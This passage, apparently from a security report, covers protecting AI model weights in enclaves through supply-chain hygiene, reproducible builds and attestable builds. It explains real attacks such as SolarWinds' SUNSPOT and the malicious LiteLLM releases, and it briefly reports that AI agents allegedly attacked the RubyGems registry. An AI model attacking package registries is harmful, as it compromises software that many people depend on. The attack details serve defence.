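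An insider at the laboratory would not need two years to reach the position Jia Tan held in March 2023. Someone who already prepares the inputs for the enclave build can hand over an archive, a base image or a folder of copied libraries that differs from what colleagues reviewed. The developer can prevent this for its own code by having the build service fetch the approved commit directly and generate everything else itself, so that nobody hands it files. No one who can approve commits should also be able to change the build service's settings.

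## Third-party packages and closed components in an AI inference image

The xz-utils attacker reached the SSH server through a single small library. An image that serves a language model contains several hundred packages, and the laboratory that approves its measurement wrote only a small part of the code. Some of the rest, including much of the code that drives the GPU, is distributed without source code.

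### What the image contains

A common arrangement is a confidential virtual machine that runs open-source serving software on NVIDIA GPUs. Its image contains a Linux kernel, the basic files of a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, the Python interpreter, and many packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index. These packages include PyTorch, the library that organises the model's arithmetic, and a serving engine such as vLLM, which queues requests and divides GPU memory among them. PyTorch calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries for operations such as matrix multiplication, and these libraries reach the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so it too can read the decrypted weights.

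Debian compiles packages on its own servers, but PyPI does not compile anything. Each project builds its package wherever it likes and uploads the result, usually as a wheel, a ZIP archive ready to install. A wheel can contain readable Python, compiled machine code or both.

| Component | Is the source public? | Who builds it | Can an outsider rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and distribution base | Yes, apart from some firmware | The distribution | Mostly, for Debian |
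| Python interpreter | Yes | The distribution or the image's publisher | Usually |
| Packages written only in Python | Yes | Each project | Under half matched in tests |
| Packages with compiled parts | Usually | Each project | Seldom with the same bytes |
| PyTorch and vLLM | Yes | Each project's build service | A working copy, but hardly the same bytes |
| CUDA libraries | Mostly not | NVIDIA | Mostly not |
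| GPU driver | Only the kernel modules | NVIDIA, though users can compile the modules | Only the kernel modules |

The weights pass through the components in the last three rows, which are the ones outsiders can check least. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that a flaw or an upstream compromise in any third-party part of the image could let someone use the enclave program to steal the model.

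### What pinning by hash settles

Many Python projects name the packages they need and let the installer fetch the newest versions that fit. Pinning by hash replaces this with a fixed list. A tool such as uv or pip-compile finds every package the program needs, directly or indirectly, and chooses one version of each. It then writes the SHA-256 hash of each file into a lock file, which the team commits with its code. At every later build, the installer hashes the files it downloads and stops if a hash doesn't match the list. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so every build that passes this check uses the files the team locked.

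Version numbers alone give weaker protection than a lock file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a lock file, because it records only names and versions. One version can have many files, for different processors and operating systems, and someone with a stolen publishing token could once add files to a release that was years old. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's July announcement that it now refuses new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

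A publisher can point a container image tag such as "latest" to a different image, so a team has to pin the image's digest, which is its hash. Pinning the base image is still not enough if the build then installs the current version of each package. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) compared original images with rebuilt ones and found that in half of the cases, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

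A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If a team creates its lock file while a malicious release is current, the installer will accept the malicious file at every build. The hash also does not show which source the file came from. In 2025, a matching hash did not guarantee the same files on disk either, because uv unpacked some ZIP archives differently from other installers. PyPI explained the problem when it began to reject such archives, and had no evidence of an attack through its registry. An enclave's measurement covers the unpacked files, so unpacking an archive differently would at least change the measurement.

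### How many published packages match their source

Someone can check whether a package matches its source by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the published file. Dietrich and White (2026) tried this on popular Python packages in *No Snake Oil*. They collected 12,180 releases and left out the 1,731 that contained compiled parts, because neither of their two tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, builds those. Each tool finds a package's repository, picks the commit that seems to belong to the release, infers the build command and runs it. The experiment took about 24 days on one computer.

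Macaron built 68.0% of the remaining 10,449 releases and OSS Rebuild 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's builds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were byte-for-byte identical to the published wheel. Many of the differences were harmless. A wheel records the version of the tool that built it and the hashes of its own files, so one changed line alters at least two files. Dietrich and White wrote daleq4py to remove such differences by explicit rules and compare what is left. Among builds whose Python source they had already matched to the wheel, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's, or 34% and 42% of all 10,449 releases. The rules are meant to remove only differences that cannot affect behaviour, but the researchers checked this by reading the rules and have no machine-checked proof.

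Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison across registries in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. They took the newest file of each of 34,005 packages as of May 2026, searched public records for the source and build tools, and rebuilt each package with its registry's standard commands. They counted a match if the bytes were identical, the files inside were identical, or the only differences were in a fixed list of metadata that doesn't run. In an earlier and easier test, described by Nesbitt (2026) in *Reproducible builds in language package managers*, Benedetti and colleagues (2025) built packages repeatedly, varying conditions such as the time zone and file order, and checked whether their own builds agreed.

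| Registry | Own builds agreed (2025) | Rebuilt from public records (2026) | Matched, of those rebuilt | Matched, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 100% | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 100% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 12.2% | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0% | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The last three columns cover packages without a signed build record, and the final column is the product of the two before it. The npm figures show that a build can be perfectly repeatable and still be hard to check, because an outsider has to discover which commit, tools and commands to use. RubyGems improved mainly because the newer study fixed the timestamps. Solarin and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, since a better tool might match more packages. But they could not test packages that link to no public repository, which made up 14.7%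 to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

Provenance attestations are signed build records that name the commit and automated workflow behind a release. Rebuilds matched the published package much more often for packages that had these records. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the records, the match rate was nearly as high. Using the records added 3.6 percentage points on PyPI and less elsewhere, so most of the advantage came from how such projects build their software. The most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool. For example, one package was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which turns Python into C, but the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files.

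Solarin and colleagues also found that wheels with compiled parts match far less often than pure Python. This is a problem for an inference image, because PyTorch, the tokeniser and most of the other packages that do heavy work are compiled. Dietrich and White left out packages of this kind. A laboratory can avoid relying on the publisher's build service by compiling PyTorch from source and using its own copy, which doesn't have to match the published file. Others would still need a way to confirm the laboratory's build, which is hard for whole images. Reproducible Builds reported on a study of 2,000 GitHub repositories in which only 56% of the build recipes produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were reproducible without further configuration.

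### NVIDIA's closed compilers and drivers

NVIDIA published the source of its driver's Linux kernel modules in 2022. It has not published the source of the libraries that programs use to call the driver, or of the firmware that runs on the GPU's control processor. CUDA's main mathematical libraries, cuBLAS and cuDNN, are also closed source. NCCL, which moves data between GPUs, is open source.

A program for an NVIDIA GPU is normally compiled in two stages. The first produces PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents in detail. The open-source compiler Clang can replace NVIDIA's nvcc for this stage. The second turns PTX into machine code for one generation of GPU, and for this developers depend on NVIDIA's ptxas or a similar compiler inside the driver, both of which are closed. Even if a laboratory writes all of its own GPU code, a closed compiler still produces the machine code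 that the GPU executes. The buyer can't check that compiler with diverse double-compiling, which requires the compiler's source.

NVIDIA also makes the chip, which reads the weights anyway, so trusting its drivers and compilers adds less risk than it otherwise would. It still adds some, because NVIDIA releases new versions many times a year, and a saboteur can change software much more easily than a chip already in a data centre. Using old, well-known versions removes part of this added risk for the buyer.

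The buyer can also compare the signed statement that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce about their firmware and related driver components with signed reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A match shows that NVIDIA released the software, which rules out tampering in transit but not by an insider at NVIDIA. Large customers could also compare the hashes of the files they received. Matching hashes would make it unlikely that someone had prepared a special version for one of them, and the check takes almost no effort.

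Inspecting ptxas itself is harder. NVIDIA supplies tools that disassemble compiled GPU code, so a team can inspect what ptxas produces from the team's programs, but the disassembler is also closed. The CUDA licence forbids reverse engineering the toolkit, so a buyer who wants to analyse ptxas should get written permission first. It would be better to ask NVIDIA to let an independent auditor read the source, watch the company compile it and report the hash of the result. As a loose precedent, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside firm has examined Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access its Nitro machines. Another option is to use AMD GPUs. AMD's GPU compiler and most of its libraries are open source, but its firmware is not, and a laboratory would have to check whether the particular GPU supports confidential computing.

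### Code compiled after the measurement

The launch measurement covers what the enclave loads at the start, but many inference stacks compile more code afterwards. PyTorch can turn a model's operations into small programs in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. Triton compiles them to PTX and then runs the copy of ptxas bundled with it. vLLM relies on this PyTorch feature for much of its speed. The GPU driver's compiler also runs whenever a program supplies PTX without machine code for the GPU in use. Developers accept compilation after launch because the fastest code depends on the GPU, the model's dimensions and the number of requests handled together.

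The enclave therefore contains compilers, and the launch measurement does not include a hash of the code they produce. A measured compiler's output should be predictable if all its inputs are measured too. But the inputs include settings and model files that may come from outside the image. Some systems also time several versions of a program and keep the fastest, and the fastest version can differ from one start to the next. A reviewer then has no fixed output to examine. A compiler bug like the one behind the sudo patch could take effect only on the production GPU, in compiled code that nobody has tested.

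Cached compiled code is a more immediate danger. PyTorch, Triton and the driver save compiled code in cache directories to avoid recompiling it at the next start. If a cache directory is on a disk the host controls, the host's operator might be able to replace the code without changing the launch measurement. The cache should either be part of the measured image or start empty in protected memory.

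A team can avoid most of this by compiling everything on the build machine, putting the results into the image and removing the compilers. NVIDIA's driver has a setting that disables its own compilation of PTX. The enclave can then block any program file that was not in the image. Testers get the same code that will run in production, though this doesn't make ptxas trustworthy. The team then needs a separate image, with its own reference value, for each type of GPU and perhaps for each model. The server may also be slower on input sizes that the team did not foresee.

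If run-time compilation has to stay, the enclave could compile before requesting the key. Compilation mostly needs the dimensions of the weights, so random values could replace the real ones. The enclave could then add a hash of the compiled code to its attestation, since several platforms, including Intel's TDX, allow extra measurements after launch. The team would have to fix the choice of program versions in advance, learn the expected hash from a trial run on the same kind of GPU, and block any compilation after key release.

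### Package compromises in 2026

In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to many companies' models. The first attack came through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Trend Micro, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository in late February and stole an access token. Aqua did not replace its credentials all at once, and some stolen ones still worked. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used them to change 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds, so that they pointed to code that collected secrets from the builds.

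LiteLLM's build ran Trivy. On 24 March two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, while *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's own account by Dholakia and Jaff, puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the servers. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies, according to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university.

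*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* presents the LiteLLM attack as a mismatch between source and package, which a rebuild from source should reveal. But rebuild tools may not yet be able to perform this check. Dietrich and White ran OSS Rebuild on LiteLLM 1.83.13, which was released after the attack, and the rebuild failed because OSS Rebuild did not support the project's build tool.

LiteLLM replaced its release system and promised isolated environments and stronger security gates in its *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October an attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the official release process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the process and start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete records. The two-person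 rule did not prevent the release because one attacker controlled both people's accounts. LiteLLM believes the access tokens came from the logs of its own internal deployment, which was open to the internet. It has seen cases of the coding agent Claude Code putting a user's GitHub token into a response body, and logs that store those bodies would then contain the token.

The malicious container image's build records listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real project is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A check that only confirmed that a build record existed would have passed, so the check must compare the repository with a name the team wrote down beforehand. The image was available for over two and a half hours under tags including "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who had pinned an earlier digest would not have received it.

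*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious code in files that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM. In an enclave, a forgotten package could run code the same way in the process that holds the model weights. A team can list the startup files in its image and reject any it did not expect. The paper also describes remote code loading, which means that pinned and measured code could fetch more code that nobody had measured.

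Microsoft's agent-framework package had a similar startup file in two releases on 17 November. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) says the attacker uploaded the second after PyPI had blocked the first. The framework still worked normally while the code searched up to 300 other processes for secrets and requested new access tokens from cloud services, including tokens that identify an automated build. Investigators could not confirm that it received any. If a build machine can obtain the right to publish an enclave image, an attacker needs only a few seconds on that machine to obtain it too. Replacing the stored passwords afterwards will not cancel tokens already issued.

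Registries may also face attacks by AI agents. Willison links to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems in May. A laboratory that tests such agents has a particular reason to keep its evaluation systems and enclave builds off public registries.

### Remedies and what they cost

Delaying updates is the easiest remedy. PyPI gives three days as an example, and installers can now enforce such a delay. Three days would have been ample for both LiteLLM attacks, which PyPI blocked within three hours, but far too short for xz-utils. Delays also hold back fixes for known flaws. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. For an enclave, somebody should read those updates before they are installed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed enclave program to serve many models without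 frequent changes, which makes waiting easier than for most software.

Build machines also need limits. In a Help Net Security interview about the Microsoft case, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing from an internal mirror of approved versions, deleting the build environment after each job, having credentials expire within an hour, and blocking outbound connections except to approved addresses. These measures take some engineering, and the mirror will still include a malicious package if someone approves it.

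A laboratory can go further and vendor its dependencies, which means keeping their source in its own repository and compiling them from it. Upgrades then appear as changes that reviewers can read, and a malicious release uploaded with a stolen PyPI token doesn't enter the build automatically. But the laboratory has to compile PyTorch and dozens of other packages itself, follow their security notices and check its copies against the original repositories, in case an insider altered one. It also has to run each project's build scripts, which can execute arbitrary code, so those builds should run on separate machines without network access. Vendoring doesn't help with ptxas or cuBLAS, because their source is closed.

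A package left out of the image needs none of this work. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, along with more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says LiteLLM was safe because it calls Mistral's service over ordinary web requests and never installs the package. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the enclave needs and auditing them. But engineers then lose the shell and other tools they would use to diagnose a fault. Python and PyTorch also bring in many components that are hard to remove. Moving request routing, billing and logging out of the enclave that holds the weights is probably the easiest way to remove a lot of code from it.

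The same guide describes a more radical design in which only the GPU or other accelerator can decrypt the weights, and programs on the CPU pass along data they cannot read. Most of the Python packages would then have no direct access to the weights, but the closed firmware and the GPU code still would. The accelerator would also have to support the design. In the guide's alternative design, the CPU enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so every library in that process remains a risk.

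Pattern Labs and Anthropic also tell teams to vet the compiler, the image builder and the shell utilities on the build machine, because any of these could alter the enclave image if compromised. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that enclave build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have replaced them. Encrypting the connection and pinning hashes fixes that particular mistake with almost no work. Vetting the compiler takes far more work, and a team that cannot do it should at least install the same old, widely used version on every build machine and require review before any upgrade.

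## Tying the measured binary to the reviewed source

A team can review every line of its enclave code, pin every package and still approve the wrong measurement if an attacker controls the machine that compiles the code. An attack on SolarWinds, made public in December 2020, shows how a build can be compromised this way. Many large companies and US government agencies used the company's Orion software to manage their networks, and attackers added a backdoor to it during compilation while the source repository stayed clean.

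CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the program that inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software. The program, also called SUNSPOT, ran on a SolarWinds build server and checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If the tool was compiling Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. Anyone who opened the file before or after the build saw the original code.

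The attackers tried to avoid causing a build error, which would have made developers investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if its hash matched the version they had prepared for, and the added code turned off compiler warnings about itself. They could also signal SUNSPOT to finish its work and exit, because killing it halfway might have left an altered file behind. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that, by SolarWinds' account, the attackers first broke in on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code. The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike examined probably dates from February 2020.

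According to SecurityWeek, the attackers seem to have picked only a few hundred customers to receive further malware. Someone who wants model weights has far fewer targets and might need only one bad build of one enclave image. As with xz-utils, attestation would not help, because the reference value would come from the altered image. Compiling again on the same server would not help either. A build on a clean machine would have produced a different file, but many builds produce different bytes each time, so the difference would have been weak evidence of tampering.

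### Removing the differences between builds

Reproducible builds remove these accidental differences. Levsen's talk on Debian's reproducible builds, *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), has a slide of common reasons builds fail to reproduce, which lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and then "all the rest". The table lists the other causes, mostly from AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* and Arko and Asad's *Kettle* (2026).

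| What varies | How it gets into the output | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compilers and archive tools write the current time into files | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives tools a fixed time to write |
| Location | Linkers record the full path of the build directory | Use compiler options that replace the path |
| Order | File systems list files in no fixed order, and parallel jobs finish in varying order | Sort the files before packing or linking them |
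| Random values | Some compilers generate random internal names | Give the compiler a fixed seed |
| Surroundings | Build scripts pick up settings or libraries from the machine | Build in a sandbox that contains only declared inputs |
| Signatures | Most signing methods mix in a random number | Sign after measuring, or supply the finished signature as an input |

Signatures are difficult to reproduce safely. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Attestable Builds* that a signing method can leak its private key if its random numbers become predictable, so builders can't use a fixed seed to make signatures repeatable. Enclave platforms avoid part of the problem. Intel's SGX, which shields part of a single process, leaves the signer out of the measurement, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves record the signing certificate in a separate register. But if the image contains a signed component,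 such as a boot loader, a new signature on that component changes the image's measurement.

Keeping a build reproducible also takes continuing work, because any new version of a tool can bring a difference back. Debian's developers have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs and needed twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible image. A small Go program is much easier to make reproducible. Since version 1.21, anyone can rebuild the Go compiler bit for bit, and its -trimpath option keeps build paths out of the programs it compiles. That is a good reason to write the part of an enclave that receives the key in Go or a language with similar tools.

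No test can prove that a build will always be reproducible. A team can look for hidden variation with reprotest, which builds the same source under different conditions, and use diffoscope to find where two outputs differ.

### Independent rebuilders

Reproducible builds improve security only if independent people keep rebuilding the software and comparing the results. A program called rebuilderd automates this for Linux distributions. It monitors a distribution's official package servers and tries to reproduce what they publish.

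Debian's build machines write a .buildinfo file that records the exact version of every package present during a build. The service reproduce.debian.net installs the same versions, repeats the build and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. Levsen, who works on the service, counts five or six rebuilderd instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asks for more, and asks his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him.

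When a build server and a rebuilder get the same hash, either both builds were clean or someone altered both in the same way. The second explanation becomes less likely with each additional rebuilder that has different administrators and a different hosting company. To get past five such rebuilders, the SolarWinds attackers would have needed to get SUNSPOT working on all five. However, a subverted compiler that all five install would have the same effect.

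A mismatch between the rebuilt binary and the measured one may come from a backdoor, but the cause is usually a timestamp. A team that sees harmless mismatches every week will stop investigating them, so rebuilding is useful for detecting tampering only once nearly everything is reproducible.

Debian (2026) packages repro-threshold, an add-on for its installer that is meant to accept a package only when enough rebuilders confirm it. A laboratory could apply the same rule to key release by having its key service accept a new reference value only after two of three build systems, run by different people, report the same measurement. An insider who controls one build server could no longer get a bad image approved alone.

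Debian publishes reproducibility rates from two tests. One repeats each official build as exactly as possible. The other, which is harder to pass, builds packages twice under deliberately different conditions. These are the figures for 64-bit PCs. Trixie is the current stable release, and forky is the next one.

| Test | Packages | Reproduced | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the official build | forky | 97.2% | May 2026 |
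| Repeat of the official build | trixie | 95.6% | May 2026 |
| Repeat of the official build | trixie security updates | 82.7% | May 2026 |
| Deliberately varied conditions | forky | 96.3% | October 2025 |
| Deliberately varied conditions | forky | 95.4% | June 2026 |

The first three rows are from Levsen. The October and June figures in the last two rows are from Reproducible Builds, and between them the share of packages that built but did not reproduce rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. The low rate for security updates comes from only 15 failures, but a team has to install those updates quickly, so it should check them individually. Since May 2026 Debian has kept new packages out of forky if they cannot be reproduced, and has held back new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. The release team can grant exceptions, and packages that were never reproducible may stay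 for now.

Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS build environment and never found more than two failing packages, but that set is much smaller than Debian's, so the two rates are not comparable.

Levsen shows a system where 60 of 2,268 packages are not reproducible, which leaves about 97% that are. At that rate, an enclave image with 400 Debian packages would contain about ten that nobody can check by rebuilding. A team can list these with Debian's debian-repro-status tool, and ten is few enough to remove or fix by hand.

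### From a source commit to a measurement

AWS gives a worked example for a Nitro enclave, a virtual machine with no storage of its own and no direct network access. The software in the example is mpc-lib, a cryptographic library published by Fireblocks.

1. The team downloads the source from GitHub.
2. A build recipe names an Ubuntu 22.04 base image by its hash and the build tools by version, for instance cmake 3.22.1-1ubuntu1.22.04.2.
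3. The tools compile the library in one container. The recipe copies only the finished library into a second container, so the compiler does not end up in the enclave.
4. Kaniko, a program that builds container images, packs the second container and sets its timestamps to zero. The resulting image has a hash that begins 1e2a520c.
5. Amazon's nitro-cli tool turns the container into an enclave image and prints three measurements. PCR0 covers the whole image file and begins fac540c3. PCR1 covers the kernel and start-up data, and PCR2 covers the application.
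6. The host starts the enclave, which requests a signed attestation document containing PCR0. A verifier who has carried out the first five steps elsewhere compares that value with their own.

If the two values match, the enclave is running the image that this recipe produces. The key service can then release the key only to an enclave with that PCR0.

The recipe's download command takes the newest source instead of a named commit, so anyone who follows the instructions after Fireblocks changes the library will get a different hash. The recipe fixes the version of build-essential, a package that mainly installs the compiler, but not the version of the compiler itself. A later rebuild could therefore use a newer compiler and fail to match even if nobody had tampered with the code. Naming the commit and installing every package from a dated snapshot of Ubuntu's archive would fix both problems.

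A matching PCR0 also does not show that the binaries in the image match their source. The base image consists of programs that Ubuntu compiled, and the kernel is prebuilt too, since no step in the recipe builds one. Two people who get the same PCR0 have put the same prebuilt files into an image, but someone still has to rebuild those files to check them against their source. A laboratory that reports a reproducible measurement should say whether it starts from source or from other people's binaries.

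Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* reports poor results from the same exercise on real products. The messaging service Signal runs an enclave that finds which of a user's contacts have accounts, and the Signal app contains the enclave's expected measurement. Signal published two sets of build instructions for the first version of this enclave. They fixed packages by version instead of by hash, and they downloaded Intel's SGX development kit without verifying it. Neither set worked, and Signal soon replaced that version of the enclave.

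MobileCoin, a payment network, supplied a prebuilt container for rebuilding its enclave. Rebuilding that container from its recipe would probably not have given the same hash, so outsiders had to use MobileCoin's copy. That copy contained hundreds of megabytes of binaries and was very hard to audit. Intel's build of the enclaves that sign SGX attestations was reproducible, but it relied on a precompiled installer downloaded from Intel without a hash check.

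Trail of Bits concludes that hardly anyone verifies these builds. To address this, it helped move the SGX development kit to the Nix package manager. Nix requires a hash for everything it downloads and builds each package in a sandbox, so a build that depends on something undeclared usually fails during development.

### Attestable builds

A whole inference image is hard to build reproducibly. Only people with the source code can check a binary by rebuilding it, and a laboratory may not want to publish its source code. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build inside an enclave and having the hardware sign a record of it. Anyone can then check the record without repeating the build.

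To begin the build, an ordinary server, which nobody has to trust, starts a fresh enclave from a public image whose measurement is known. Inside the enclave, a small program called the Enclave Client opens a sandbox. The sandbox downloads the repository, including its build scripts, and sends the client a hash of the whole snapshot. The client accepts this hash only once, before any code from the repository has run.

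Once the build begins, the design treats the sandbox as hostile, because a build script can run any code its author chooses. When the build ends, the sandbox reports a hash of the output, and the Enclave Client has the hardware sign the measurement of the enclave's own image, the hash of the source and the hash of the output together. The signed record goes into a tamper-evident public log, and the server destroys the enclave. Whoever receives the output hashes it and compares the result with the record.

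The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures an enclave only when it starts. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could later alter the Enclave Client's memory and replace the source hash with that of a harmless version. The output hash doesn't need this protection because a false one would not match the file people receive.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves and took an average of 42.1 seconds to start. Hugenroth and colleagues tested it on eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. Building all eleven took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, which is 14% longer. With gVisor, a stronger sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, the builds took 2 hours 14 minutes. None of the programs needed source changes, and the build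 configuration usually needed fewer than ten new lines.

The 14% increase is for the weaker sandbox. A team whose build runs scripts from hundreds of outside packages should probably use gVisor and accept an increase of about 60%, since a laboratory does not build its enclave image often. It should also disconnect the sandbox from the network once the sources are downloaded. Hugenroth and colleagues do not require cutting off the network if the build pins its dependencies. But if a script downloaded an unpinned file and packed it into the output, the build would still get a valid record, and the source hash would not cover that file.

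The builder's image also needs a trustworthy measurement. In the prototype, this image is 1,473 megabytes and includes all the compilers, so its measurement covers them. Hugenroth and colleagues leave a fully verified image to future work, but recommend making the first image reproducible. Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, does this with StageX, a deterministic toolchain. A verifier can rebuild Kettle's image from public source and check the measurement before accepting any of its records. But Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, so a malicious build script might be able to interfere with the program that writes the record. Neither system has both a reproducible image and an inner sandbox, though it seems possible to combine them.

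A laboratory can use such a record without publishing its code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a builder for private source that publishes only

*d* = (*h*<sub>S</sub>, *h*<sub>Conf</sub>, *m*<sub>B</sub>)

where *h*<sub>S</sub> is the hash of the source, *h*<sub>Conf</sub> the hash of the build configuration and *m*<sub>B</sub> the measurement of the finished image. The hardware signs a hash of *d*. An outsider who later sees *m*<sub>B</sub> in an attestation knows that the image came from the source with hash *h*<sub>S</sub>, and an auditor who has read that source can confirm its hash. Without the auditor, the outsider learns almost nothing, because a hash does not reveal what the source does.

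### Repeating one build on several vendors' hardware

An attestable build replaces trust in the people who run the build server with trust in the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have broken the integrity protection of some enclave hardware in recent years, including AMD's SEV-SNP. Hugenroth and colleagues answer that vendors usually fix such flaws quickly, and that verifiers can then reject records from the old firmware, revoke the affected software and rebuild it. This approach suits ordinary software but does much less for model weights, since revoking a bad image does not recover leaked weights.

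Their stronger suggestion is to run the same reproducible build in enclaves from several vendors, such as Intel, AMD and Arm, and accept the output only if all the hashes agree. The result is sound if at least one vendor is honest, even if the verifier doesn't know which.

This requires a reproducible build, which attestable builds were supposed to make unnecessary. A laboratory could use the method for the small program that receives the key and rely on one vendor for the rest of the image. The prototype ran only on Amazon's hardware, so nobody has yet measured the overhead of the full arrangement.

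Physical access is a further problem. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from Kettle's threat model, and a laboratory that owns its data centre employs people who can open the machines. If the laboratory built the binary once there and once at a cloud provider, no single group of staff could touch both machines. This again works only if the two outputs can be compared.

### Would attestable builds have stopped xz-utils and SolarWinds?

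Hugenroth and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that attestable builds would have prevented the xz-utils and SolarWinds attacks or made them much less feasible. In the October 2025 edition, they added a weaker alternative, that attestable builds might have made the attacks easier to detect.

The paper correctly argues that a signed record linking the xz-utils release archive to the repository would have forced Jia Tan to commit the trigger in public, as would building from the repository. But its list of threats also includes a backdoor planted in the repository by someone who has become a co-maintainer, with xz-utils as the example. The paper calls this threat "an orthogonal supply chain concern", separate from tampering with the build. The method would therefore have turned the xz-utils attack into one that the paper does not claim to stop.

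The weaker claim seems fair, because a few added lines in a build script are easier to question than a binary test file, so detection would have been somewhat more likely. The stronger claim does not seem fair, because users would also have had to demand a record for the right step. If Debian had built its package attestably from Jia Tan's archive, the record would have been valid even though the package contained the backdoor.

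Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest that reproducible builds may not work for archives like this one, because the generated files differ between machines. PostgreSQL has overcome this problem and produces reproducible archives.

The SolarWinds claim is stronger. SUNSPOT was a separate program on the build server, and a program on the host cannot change files in an enclave's memory. If the attackers had instead added SUNSPOT to the enclave's image, the measurement would have changed. Someone comparing it with the expected value would have noticed, but that value would have had to come from outside SolarWinds' network, because the attackers had been inside the network for over a year.

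The Enclave Client records the source hash before the build, and nothing checks later that the compiler read those same files. A malicious compiler plug-in or package inside the sandbox could still swap a file after the client hashed it, much as SUNSPOT did, and the record would look normal. Hugenroth and colleagues accept that a malicious build dependency can tamper with the build this way. They rely on the log to identify the affected outputs once someone has discovered the dependency. Making the source files read-only during the build would block the simplest version of this attack, but would not stop a compiler that ignores what it reads.

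### Zero-knowledge proofs of compilation

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, replace the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof. They run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that records every step of a program and encodes the steps as a system of polynomial equations. The virtual machine uses these equations to produce a short proof that the compiler ran correctly, which others can check without repeating the run.

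The two sides first agree on a compiler binary and note its hash. The developer then compiles a source file in the virtual machine and publishes a receipt, which contains the hash of the source, the compiler's output and the proof. If the receipt passes the check, running that compiler on that source produced that output. Anyone relying on the receipt has to trust that the proof system is sound and that its software has no serious bugs, but doesn't have to trust a chip maker or the owner of the build server.

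The prototype uses RISC Zero, an existing virtual machine of this kind, and ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines written for teaching. Ron and Monperrus compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. They picked the library files by hand because ChibiCC cannot handle many features that real C code uses.

| | Random programs | OpenSSL | libsodium |
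|---|---|---|---|
| Median file size | 2.4 KB | 1.9 KB | 1.2 KB |
| Largest file | 83 KB | 8.6 KB | 20 KB |
| Normal compilation, median | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof, median | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Checking the proof, median | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |

Compilation with a proof took roughly ten thousand times as long as normal compilation, and more for the library files. The slowest program took 979 seconds, and the largest receipt was 114 megabytes. At that speed, ten megabytes of source in files of the largest size tested would take about 33 hours, and an inference image contains far more than ten megabytes. A production compiler such as Clang would take even longer because it does much more work per line than ChibiCC.

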